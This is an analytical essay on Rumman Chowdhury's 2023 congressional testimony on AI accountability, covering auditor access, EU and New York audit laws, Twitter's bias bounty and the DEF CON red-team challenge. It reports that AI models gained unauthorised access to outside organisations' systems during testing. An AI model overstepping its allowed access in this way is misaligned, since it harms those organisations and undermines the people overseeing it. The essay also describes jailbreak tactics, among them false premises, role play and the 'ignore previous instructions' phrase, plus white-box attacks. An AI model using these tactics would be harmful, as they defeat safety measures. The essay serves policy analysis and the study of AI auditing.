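# Rumman Chowdhury's June 2023 Testimony to the House Science Committee on AI Accountability

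## The hearing, the witness and her case for governance

On 22 June 2023, the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury testified about AI accountability before the US House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. She addressed who gets to check an AI system, apart from the company that built it, and what protects those people when they do. She argued that outside checking would help the American AI industry, and she asked Congress for four things, including access to models for independent researchers and a global oversight body.

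The hearing took place almost seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced most of the public to large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Hearing Charter* (2023) states that the hearing's purpose was to discuss how the federal government could advance AI in a "trustworthy and beneficial" way. Staff also listed questions for members, including what would follow if the country fell behind China. Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman from Oklahoma, opened with the same worry, citing a ranking in which Chinese universities took nine of the top ten places for AI papers published. Anyone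 asking for more oversight had to explain why it would not make the United States lose its lead, and Chowdhury devoted much of her testimony to doing so.

Five witnesses spoke. Their main requests, as they appear in the official transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), were these:

- Jason Matheny, head of the policy research institute RAND, wanted developers to assess risks before training very large models and to test the models before release.
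- Shahin Farshchi, a partner at the venture capital firm Lux Capital, wanted Congress to fund a public pool of computing power so that Google, Amazon and Microsoft would not lock up the market.
- Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (and a company in which Lux had invested), wanted incentives for open science and open-source software.
- Chowdhury wanted the government to invest in public accountability and transparency for AI systems.
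- Dewey Murdick, director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wanted wider AI literacy, more skilled workers, and close monitoring of whether each new policy works.

### The witness and her recommendations

Chowdhury had worked in the industry she testified about. She trained as a social scientist, has a doctorate in political science, and told the committee that she thinks first about how a system affects people. The consulting company Accenture hired her to build a practice in what the industry calls responsible AI, where she advised Fortune 500 companies and her team built a tool for finding and reducing bias in corporate algorithms. She then founded Parity, a start-up that audited algorithms. From February 2021 to November 2022 she directed Twitter's team for machine learning ethics, transparency and accountability, which held a public contest to find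 bias in one of the company's algorithms. She lost that job in the layoffs after Elon Musk bought Twitter. By the time of the hearing she had co-founded a nonprofit, Humane Intelligence, and was helping to organise a mass test of language models at the DEF CON hacker conference. The committee listed her as a Harvard fellow.

Her fullest account of her position is the written statement, Chowdhury (2023), in *Submitted Written Testimony for Full Committee Hearing*. It carries the date July 22, a month after the hearing actually took place. The four recommendations are:

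1. The government should support access to AI models, so that independent researchers can study and audit them.
2. It should pay for independent red teaming and ethical hacking, and give the people who do this work legal protection.
3. It should set up a domestic technology body to assist the agencies that already oversee AI.
4. It should help to create a global organisation for governing AI, and take part in it.

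An audit, in this context, is a structured check of an automated system against stated criteria, such as whether a hiring tool treats men and women alike. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or produce something harmful, to find its flaws. An ethical hacker looks for flaws for the public good and reports them, whether or not the company invited the work. Model access is what a tester may see or use, ranging from typing questions into a chatbot, as any customer can, to inspecting the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) and its training data.

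### Brakes and speed

Chowdhury's four requests rest on the argument that more governance should lead to more use of AI, which she put as the slogan "governance is innovation". "Brakes help you drive faster," she told the committee, because people feel comfortable at high speed when they know they can stop. Similarly, a company will not use an AI system if nobody there can predict what it will do or tell whether using it would break the law. Standards, guidelines and laws define where the company can safely experiment.

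She then turned to international competition. She brought up a leaked Google memo, which had warned that open-source models were catching up with closed ones, and the fear that America would fall behind unless it invested in AI development at all costs. She rejected that fear, saying that processors and powerful models were only part of a strong industry and that "the real competitive advantage is trustworthiness". She did not spell out her reasoning, which is presumably that if everyone can soon have a good model, buyers will choose the one they can rely on.

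Chowdhury defined governance as a spectrum, from norms and codes of conduct through standards and benchmarks to oversight and regulation. That breadth makes the slogan easier to defend, because hardly anyone believes that a published benchmark stifles innovation. When members of Congress worry about stifling innovation, they mean binding law. The car analogy fits binding law less well, because the law lets someone other than the driver press the brake. A company that wants its own brakes can fit them without help from Congress, so the case for law needs a further reason, such as harm to people outside the company or competitors who skip the safety work. Chowdhury gave such a reason when she said that outsiders cannot verify the true effects of a closed system, however conscientious its staff. But that is an argument about protecting the public, and it would hold even if governance slowed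 companies down.

When Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, asked her to elaborate on the adoption claim, Chowdhury replied that if the Fortune 500 companies she had helped did not implement an AI system, it was "99% of the time" because they could not reliably trust or predict the outcome. She was relying on recollection and gave no count of projects and named no study. Companies that call in a specialist in responsible AI are also more likely than others to have that worry. Her answer treated companies' inability to predict the system and their uncertainty about what the law allowed as a single obstacle. Clear rules resolve the legal uncertainty, but they help with an unpredictable model only if they also require testing. A clear rule can also prohibit a system or make it too expensive for a small company.

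Two fellow witnesses gave Chowdhury some support. Farshchi, who did not sell ethics services, complained that companies training models could not tell whether using certain datasets was illegal or unethical, and thought it would be a huge step forward if the government supplied data that removed the doubt. Matheny explicitly picked up the brakes analogy, saying that American government testing had propelled innovation in pharmaceuticals because consumers use a technology more when they trust that it is safe. Matheny's opening statement had also warned that a major AI accident could erase the American lead, much as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power. Chowdhury's argument depends on governance reassuring corporate managers, while Matheny's depends on it reassuring consumers, so either could be right without the other.

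Other evidence at the hearing weighed against Chowdhury's case for governance. According to the charter of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, the share of companies using AI more than doubled between 2017 and 2022, when the United States had very little law written specifically for AI. Adoption might have grown even faster with better rules, but legal uncertainty did not stop it. Murdick recalled that when the United States restricted its satellite industry's dealings with China, European and Japanese manufacturers developed products free of American export controls and took market share. The example shows that rules can push business abroad, but its relevance is limited because Murdick offered it as a warning to monitor policies after passing them, and export controls differ from safety standards. Farshchi said engineers did not yet know all the ways self-driving cars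 fail, so they could not yet say what tests a safe one should pass.

The brakes argument seems most convincing where buyers cannot judge safety for themselves and testers already know roughly what to look for, as with medicines. The panel did not prove that it holds for governance and innovation in general, and nobody offered a measurement. The claim about competitive advantage is weaker still. Trust may decide which of several strong models a hospital buys, but it doesn't give developers the chips to train one. The charter described computing power as a significant bottleneck and put the cost of training GPT-4 at over $100 million, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 four years earlier.

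### The word "trustworthy"

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, objected to calling AI trustworthy. He told Matheny that the word credits AI with human qualities when "it's just a piece of software". Lawmakers could talk about efficacy, robustness or repeatability, he argued, but evocative terms like "trustworthy", or talk of an AI that shares our values, would not help them write a rule. He preferred Murdick's remark that people sometimes trust AI when they shouldn't and fail to trust it when they should, which treats trust as something people do.

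Matheny answered that engineers already use the word for objects. When people say they trust a seatbelt or an antilock braking system, they mean that it behaves as predicted and is safe, reliable and robust in a range of conditions. Obernolte agreed that these qualities can be measured but still thought the word misleading, because the public already tended to think of AI as something like a person.

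Chowdhury was closer to Obernolte on the underlying point than the exchange might suggest. She had written that the technology is not a mystery, is not magic and "is not alive". But her use of "trustworthy" covers more than Matheny's. A system that was unfair to the same group every time, exactly as predicted, would pass the seatbelt test, but she would not call it trustworthy. Obernolte's demand for specific measures is therefore a useful challenge to her programme, because an auditor needs to know which properties to check, and the word "trustworthy" doesn't specify them.

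### Present harms and "Terminator"

Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican and emergency physician, read an opening statement and then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. He mentioned *Terminator* and *Star Trek*, worried that systems might start "outthinking us" and do damage, and asked what guardrails would keep people both employed and safe. Chowdhury recommended retraining and easier access to new work. "We are very, very far from these things," she said of the film scenarios. She said faulty models were already causing people to lose medical care or insurance, and that Congress should concentrate on harms like those.

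She claimed there that dangerous autonomous systems are a long way off and that present harms should come first. She used the first claim to support the second, but neither depends on the other. Someone who believes the danger is close could still put present harms first, because they have identifiable victims and officials can see whether a remedy works. A person might also want to start preparing now for a danger that they believe is decades away, because the preparation will take decades.

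Later events have weakened the claim about distance. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, while it was evaluating its models, they had hacked into Hugging Face, whose chief executive had sat on the panel with Chowdhury (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. It blamed a configuration error that had given the models access to the open internet, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*. The common summary that AI agents broke out of their test environments therefore needs qualifying in Anthropic's case. The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to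 a Bloomberg report relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission itself said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Chowdhury's answer holds if "Terminator" means only a machine intent on harming humanity, since neither disclosure describes one. But McCormick's question was broader. Much of what worried McCormick is covered by software breaking into an outside organisation during a test, which happened within three years. Matheny judged this risk better than Chowdhury did at the hearing. When Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, asked about cybersecurity, Matheny said that language models that write computer code might in future produce cheap, capable cyber weapons on a scale beyond even state programmes at the time.

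Chowdhury's claim about priority holds up better, partly because it is a value judgement that no incident can refute. But it can no longer rely on future harms being distant, and the line it draws between present and future harms has moved, since a break-in at Hugging Face is now a present harm too. The choice may also be less stark in practice than her answer suggested. She and Matheny, who was thinking about cyber and biological weapons, both asked for red teaming before release. They differed on what testers should look for first, which is a real disagreement about money and attention but a smaller one than whether to test.

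### The kidney example

Her most concrete example of present harm was an algorithm that wrongly kept people of color off the kidney transplant list. She did not name it, but her description best fits the CKD-EPI equation, which the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration published in 2009. The equation estimated how much fluid a patient's kidneys filter per minute from age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. It multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher kidney function, on average, at the same creatinine level.

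In the United States, an adult who is not yet on dialysis starts to build up waiting time for a kidney when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. Suppose a white patient and a Black patient of the same age and sex have the same blood test result, which gives an estimate of 18 before any adjustment. The white patient qualifies, but the equation multiplies the Black patient's estimate by 1.159, raising it to about 20.9, which is too high. The Black patient's unadjusted estimate would have to drop to about 17.3 (20 divided by 1.159) to qualify. Waiting time weighs heavily in who receives a kidney, so the delay could prevent someone from getting a transplant.

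The harm was real and lasted for more than a decade, but the example supports her argument less well than she implied. She told the committee that "we can't even figure out how to fix these now", but kidney specialists had already found a fix for this one. In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new version of the equation without the race term. In 2022 the network that runs the American transplant system barred race-based estimates for its waiting list, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to find the Black patients whom the old calculation had held back and to apply for corrected waiting times. That work was still under way when she testified.

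CKD-EPI was also a fixed formula. Researchers fitted it to patient data once and published it in a medical journal, and it did not change with use as a retrained model can. Anyone could read the 1.159 term and find the problem without a company's permission, yet a national recommendation to drop it still took twelve years. The case is good evidence that somebody needs the authority to order a correction, but much weaker evidence for Chowdhury's first request, for access.

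## Access to AI models and independent audits

Access to AI models, which Chowdhury put first on her list, does not protect people by itself. A company has to let an outsider in, the outsider has to test the system and publish the result, and then someone with the power to change the system has to act. In the kidney equation case, the process failed patients at that last step. Chowdhury wrote mostly about the first step but did not specify how much of a model an auditor should see. In the transcript of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, Murdick admitted that "we don't know how" to request the key model and training data for oversight.

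### What an auditor can learn at each level of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguished four kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs | Run test sets, try attacks by hand, compare answers across groups |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each word | Use those probabilities to guide attacks |
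| White-box | The parameters, the model's internal activity, and the ability to retrain it | Calculate attacks, look for hidden knowledge, bring out suppressed abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, the company's own test results | Trace a fault to its cause, test what the company missed |

Querying a language model can prove that a fault exists but can't rule it out, because the model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may be telling conservative and liberal users what each wants to hear. An auditor with black-box access writes conversations for both and compares the answers. Matching answers could mean that the chatbot is fair or that the auditor wrote the wrong conversations. With white-box access, the auditor can also train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's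 internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't representing the information it would need to pander. If it succeeds, the auditor must still find out whether the model uses that information.

Access to a model's parameters also lets auditors mount stronger attacks, because they can calculate, rather than guess, how each small change to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer. For language models, the resulting inputs are often strings of gibberish that no human tester would think of typing. Auditors who can retrain a model can learn what a thief could do with a stolen copy, since a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of its safety training. With access to the training data, auditors can find problems at their source. Researchers who examined widely used datasets, for example, found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had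 overlooked.

The case for deep access has limits, some of which Casper and colleagues acknowledge. Methods for interpreting a model's internal activity are imperfect, and nobody has used them to analyse a large model thoroughly. People also found some of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by calculating them on an open-source model and then trying them on the closed one, so testers can get part of the benefit of deep access without the company's permission. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats queries as the minimum for an informative audit, but notes that they have advantages because they work on any kind of model and show how the system would actually behave.

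How much access an auditor needs therefore depends on the question. A few thousand matched applications could largely settle whether a hiring tool ranks women lower. Chowdhury wrote that outsiders can observe closed systems only "anecdotally", which understates what careful querying can show. But she was writing about a system's true impact on people. Even access to the parameters is not enough to measure that, because the auditor needs records of whom the system turned down and what happened to them.

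Auditors of the most advanced models usually get much less access than Casper and colleagues recommend. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. They rarely, if ever, saw training data or model internals, and they seldom had more than a few weeks. They also complained of very low query limits. Some companies, they said, updated a model mid-test or switched to a weaker version without telling them, so an auditor may not know which model the results describe.

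### Computing on data without seeing it

Chowdhury expected company chiefs to resist access on grounds of intellectual property, security and privacy. She called this "increasingly a concern of the past" because of privacy-enhancing technologies, which are methods for calculating something from data without revealing the data.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a hiring tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men. The company has the model and the applicants' records and doesn't want to share either. One solution is a secure enclave, a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read. The auditor writes a program that calculates the two rejection rates, and the company checks that it will output nothing else. The company then loads the model and the records in encrypted form. The enclave decrypts them, runs the program, and releases the two rates with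 a cryptographic signature that identifies the program. The auditor gets rates that the company can't alter, without seeing any applicant's file.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular score without disclosing the model's parameters.

Both methods still require some trust in the company. The enclave's signature shows which program ran, but the company could have edited the records before loading them. The auditor also has to know in advance what to calculate, whereas much of auditing is looking around until something seems odd. Casper and colleagues describe a partial remedy in which auditors freely explore a mock version of the model and data, then submit their finished tests to run on the real ones.

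The claim that these objections no longer apply was premature in 2023 and remained so in January 2026. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues concluded in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs probably had to become more efficient on large computations before anyone could rely on them at scale. Limited access can also leak secrets, because someone who analyses the probabilities a model gives to its words can work out details of its size and architecture.

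Chowdhury could have strengthened her argument by pointing out that ordinary precautions can help protect a company's secrets, so secrecy justifies careful controls on auditors' access but not refusing it. Financial auditors read confidential accounts under non-disclosure agreements, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. An AI company could similarly let auditors work on its premises, on its own machines. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor, since AI companies constantly recruit each other's researchers.

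### Europe's Digital Services Act

Chowdhury cited Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act as a model for the United States. The act regulates online platforms and search engines, and Article 40 gives researchers data from those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher could use it to study how TikTok promoted political videos before an election, but it does not give researchers a right to inspect GPT-4's parameters.

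Researchers can request the data in two ways. For material already public on a platform, they apply to the platform itself. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, they met stalled requests, inconsistent forms and poor data in the first year. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for breaches that included obstructing this kind of access.

Researchers apply to a national regulator for non-public material, such as records of what a platform recommended to users. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether to approve the researcher and, if it does, orders the platform to share the data. The European Commission's *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms* (2025) announced that this route opened in late October 2025. Chowdhury had recommended it more than two years earlier. Ireland's regulator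 does much of the work because it is responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What’s Next* reports that 103 of the 116 researchers in that regulator's survey planned to apply within a year and expected to make 602 requests in total.

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes one of the first applications, a request for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied on the day the portal opened. In February 2026, the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven criteria, including data security and independence from commercial interests. The applicants failed to prove that they were researchers, although they worked full time at universities, because they had sent documents in the wrong language.

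Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for the rejection, and advise others to prepare an application like a legal case, involving the university's lawyers and security officers from the start. This is only one rejection, but two members of the team had taken part in a pilot project on how Article 40 should work, so researchers without that experience or a helpful legal department will probably struggle as well. On 19 May 2026 officials were still meeting platforms to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Even after approval, a platform can ask to amend an order, go to mediation or appeal, according to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson.

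Chowdhury also cited Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) as a source of mandatory third-party audits, but that article requires platforms to assess their own risks. Article 37 requires the independent audits, and the European Commission (2023) adopted detailed rules for them under that article. The error matters because her recommendation depends on the distinction between a company checking itself and an outsider checking it. She knew the act well, and told the committee that she was helping to design audit methods for it.

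The audit provisions cover more of the chain than Article 40 does. Platforms must undergo an audit at least once a year, at their own expense, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. They must publish the report within three months of receiving it. Under the text from the Council of the European Union, a platform may cut confidential passages from the public version but must explain the cuts and send the complete version to regulators, who can then act on it. The weak point is that the platform hires the auditor and, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*, must also verify the auditor's competence and independence.

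### New York City's hiring law

Chowdhury's other example of mandatory auditing was New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring software, which she cited by its bill number, 1894-A. The city began to enforce it on 5 July 2023, two weeks after the hearing. The law applies to employers whose software substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the software for race and sex bias every year. They must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the software.

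The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.35 divided by 0.50, or 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

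For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because each employer decides whether its own software falls under it. An outsider therefore can't distinguish a company that is hiding an audit from one that doesn't need one. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have found a reason not to publish.

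The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. The responsible city department relied on complaints and had received only two in about two years. A rejected applicant is unlikely to complain about software that the employer never mentioned. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

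New York's experience weakens the case for a programme that starts with access, because more access for auditors would not have fixed any of the problems with the city's law. Employers could already hire auditors, who could already test the tools. The law did little because employers could decide that it didn't apply to them, the city hardly checked, and a bad audit result carried no consequence of its own.

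### Who the auditors are and who pays them

Chowdhury warned that there were too few trained, independent auditors to do the work that new laws required, and that technology companies often hired the skilled ones. Her own move from an auditing start-up to Twitter is an example.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations testing the most advanced models employ only a few hundred people full time. Among nonprofit evaluators, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has about 15 to 20 staff, and METR has between 21 and 50. The UK government's AI Security Institute is larger, with more than 100 technical staff. These figures support Chowdhury's claim of a shortage, at least for the most advanced models, but they exclude people who audit hiring tools or social media. They also don't show how many auditors leave for AI companies, so that part of her claim rests on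 experience. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models and would benefit from more demand for audits, but the small size of these groups is hard to dispute.

Chowdhury proposed public money for independent groups and for training, which would help increase the number of evaluators. Their independence is a separate problem, because they are funded by philanthropy and AI companies, and the companies have a strong say over when a test happens, what it covers and what the evaluator may publish. An evaluator that embarrasses a company may not get access to its next model.

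Brundage and colleagues compare this with the energy company Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for audits and $27 million for consulting before it collapsed in an accounting scandal. They suggest insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry could pay instead. Insurers seem a promising choice because they lose money if an audit is too generous. But there is little evidence on how any of these arrangements would work for AI, and the paper doesn't recommend one. Training more auditors won't make them independent if the companies still choose among them, no matter who pays.

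### Government access to frontier models

Chowdhury's third example was the UK government's June 2023 announcement that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would open their models to it for safety research. She didn't mention that Anthropic had made the same promise. The pledge was voluntary, and the companies have kept it in part, on terms they largely control. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had not yet let the government's institute test models before release. The institute later did so for models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but its access could be very short. Charnock and colleagues note that it had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

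Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, against companies that make general-purpose models. It can demand access to a model, including its source code, and either evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much closer than Article 40 to what Chowdhury wanted, because they cover the models themselves.

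Companies that sign the voluntary code accompanying the AI Act are also expected to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define the word. Charnock and colleagues propose that queries and basic information could be enough for a minor update, that a big jump in ability calls for some view of the model's internals, and that full white-box access suits a model whose release depends on the test results. That seems a sensible way to ration scarce auditors, but someone has to judge how big the jump is before outside testing starts, when the company knows far more than anyone else.

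In the United States, giving the government access to AI models before release is formally voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for companies to provide access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Companies have good reason to provide access voluntarily, since the government can take their products off the market. In October 2026 an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system.

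The British, European and American arrangements all give access to governments or government-appointed experts. Chowdhury had also asked for access for universities and civil society, which still mostly depend on a company's consent. Their main alternative is open models, which Delangue promoted at the hearing and which anyone can download and inspect. These models give them white-box access without a company's permission, but the training data is often unavailable, and the strongest models are closed.

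## Public red teaming and legal protection for outside testers

Anyone with an account can look for faults in a closed AI model by typing questions into it, without seeing its parameters. Chowdhury's second recommendation was that the government pay independent testers to do this and protect them from lawsuits. She also wanted the public to take part. She had already run one public contest at Twitter and was preparing a much larger one when she testified.

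### Twitter's bias bounty

In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, pointed out that Twitter's photo previews favored his face over a Black colleague's. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), three Twitter researchers, explained in *Image Cropping on Twitter* that a model trained on records of where people look in pictures scored each part of a photo for how likely it was to attract the eye. The software then centered the crop on the highest-scoring point, shifting it if necessary to stay inside the photo.

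Relying on one point turns small differences into large ones. If two faces in a photo score 0.51 and 0.50, the first gets the whole preview. A model that always scored one group's faces 2% higher would show that group every time. Twitter's researchers found that the algorithm tended to favor women over men and white people over Black people, and the company cut back its use in May 2021.

That summer Chowdhury's team at Twitter invited the public to look for problems that the researchers had missed. The contest was a bias bounty, which pays people for finding unfair behaviour in an algorithm, much as companies pay hackers for finding security flaws. Judging was harder than in a security contest because people disagree about what counts as harm. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) describes a scoring system that gave extra points for explaining how a bias would hurt a community, covering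 more than one marginalised group, and affecting more people. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected to the last criterion because it steered entrants away from small groups, such as trans people, who may suffer the worst harm. At the last minute, the team added honorable mentions for important findings that had scored too low to win.

Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, won first prize for finding that the algorithm favored young, slim and lighter-skinned faces. Other winners found that it rarely picked people in wheelchairs and that it chose English text over Arabic in memes.

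Chowdhury told the committee about two more findings that her team of PhDs hadn't thought of. Adding a single dot to a photo could move the crop, and the algorithm tended to crop out people in camouflage. She gave no test results for either, but both are plausible because high-contrast areas tend to score highly, so a dot could become the highest-scoring point, and camouflage is designed not to attract the eye.

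Twitter's bounty was cheap, with $7,000 in prizes according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021). It is good evidence that outsiders notice things insiders miss. But Twitter had already published the code and was retiring the algorithm, so it had little to keep secret and would not have to fix much. A company that still depends on a product has much more reason to refuse outside testing.

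### The DEF CON exercise

Language model companies at first refused to take part in public red teaming. Sven Cattell, founder of the AI Village, a group that runs AI events at DEF CON, had been planning a public exercise since 2022. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* describes how the companies lost interest after ChatGPT came out, when people were posting its failures online and the organisers looked like more people doing the same. The organisers decided to cancel in January 2023. A trial with community college students in Texas and support from the White House then persuaded the companies to take part. They required that players not know whose model they were testing and that the organisers wait six months before disclosing the findings.

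The event took place in August 2023, seven weeks after Chowdhury's testimony. Her nonprofit, Humane Intelligence, organised it with the AI Village and SeedAI, which promotes wider access to AI. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists eight model providers: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Microsoft also took part, and Scale AI supplied the testing platform.

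Each player had 50 minutes at a laptop and a choice of 21 tasks, which included extracting a hidden credit card number, making a model invent a US law, and getting it to claim to be human. Players submitted the conversations they thought had succeeded, and graders decided whether to award points. The three top scorers each won a graphics processor worth $4,500.

Judges sometimes disagreed about grading. One task was to make a model rate some groups of people as less valuable than others, and a player got one to write that doctors had more value than other professions. According to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, some judges thought this described the profession's value to society and did not count as a failure. Chowdhury, who was also judging, thought the answer meant that some people were worth more than others.

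### What the players found

*Generative Red Team Challenge*, a set of slides from the organisers, counts 2,244 players and 17,469 conversations. The players submitted 6,384 of their attempts for grading, and the graders accepted 2,702, or 42%. The organisers' transparency report followed in 2024. ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses. Here's what they found* gives its success rates for several tasks:

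| What the player tried to make the model do | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|
| Get a calculation wrong | 76% |
| Assert false geography | 61% |
| Misstate US law | 45% |
| Treat a majority and a minority group inconsistently | 40% |
| Say that one group of people is less valuable | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 20% |

More than half the submissions also succeeded in the tasks of revealing the credit card number or granting administrator access to a fictitious company's network.

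These percentages show how often graders accepted players' submissions, not how often the models failed. Players submitted a conversation only when they believed they had won, so the first row means that graders accepted about three in four submissions claiming a mathematical error. Only about 15% of all conversations, including abandoned ones, led to an accepted submission. That figure combines results from very different systems, because some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied products with extra layers of protection.

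The most effective tactic was to ask a question that assumed a false claim. One player asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, and the model described Qatar's large reserves of high-quality ore, although the country is not a significant producer. Claiming to be an authority also helped. Telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, a well-known trick, failed in all 580 attempts.

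Accounts of the report differ on whether role play worked. ITPro Today says that the models mostly resisted requests to act as an evil twin or a kindly grandmother, while the executive summary reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) lists role play among the successful strategies. Perhaps the companies had trained their models against well-known scripts but not new ones. CyberScoop describes a player who got a model to write a song praising the Holocaust by asking it to play an actor in a musical about Hitler.

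The false-premise result is the most useful one for policy. Chowdhury concluded from it that companies and regulators should worry less about elaborate hacks and more about chatbots confirming what users already believe. An ordinary person can trigger that failure by accident, by asking a question based on a mistaken belief.

### Criticisms of public red teaming

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six exercises, including the one at DEF CON, and surveyed the research literature. They found no agreement on what red teaming is for, how to do it, or what should happen afterwards. They concluded that offering it as the answer to every AI risk "verges on security theater", a term for measures that reassure people without making them much safer.

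One complaint was that the goals were vague. The 21 tasks at DEF CON were fairly specific, but the event's overall purpose was less so. Chowdhury told Congress that the event would educate people, address vulnerabilities and grow a new profession, but it could educate people well while fixing very few vulnerabilities.

Feffer and colleagues also found that crowds with little time concentrate on risks that are easy to trigger, so harder ones may go untested. The DEF CON figures partly support this. Players held 2,350 conversations about the credit card and 1,668 about bad math, but only 275 about false information on citizens' rights and 191 about inconsistent treatment of minorities. Cattell suggested that future events limit the number of messages in the easier tasks, so that players would try more approaches instead of prolonging a conversation until the model failed.

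People who queue at a hacker conference in Las Vegas aren't typical users. The organisers partly addressed this by bringing in 220 students from 18 states. They also argued that the realistic alternative was a company's own staff, who are even less varied. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told CyberScoop that a company can't red team at that scale internally. The graders' backgrounds matter too. At a trial at Howard University, Cattell couldn't grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural knowledge. Atypical testers can still prove that a fault exists, but they can't show how often the public will run into it.

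A more serious problem is that the companies had no duty to fix the faults. Mislove (2023), writing for the White House science office in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, stated that the organisers would give the companies the data so that they could improve their models. But outsiders can't check whether the companies acted on it, because the published conversations don't identify the company. Feffer and colleagues recommend asking after each exercise who is responsible for the repairs and how anyone will judge whether they worked.

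Anonymity also let companies take credit for openness without the risk of coming last in a comparison. Two of them, Google and Cohere, had staff among the transparency report's authors, although the report describes its analysis as independent. Cattell admitted that the agreements were "more constraining than I'd like", but getting the companies there at all had been hard. That seems a good reason to hold the event on those terms. But the event was no substitute for an audit, because nobody could use the results to decide whether a particular model was safe enough.

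The DEF CON event also did little to meet Chowdhury's request that testers be paid. In 2021 she had complained that companies get "essentially free labor" from users who expose their faults. The event's prizes totaled $13,500, or about $6 per player.

### What later exercises changed

When the organisers returned to DEF CON in August 2024, they tried to address the lack of response to testers' reports. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 hackers tested one named model, OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Representatives of its safety program judged the reports, paid cash bounties, and decided what to change in the model's documentation. Hackers therefore knew whose model they had tested, and somebody had to answer them. However, changing the documentation only warns people about a flaw without fixing the model.

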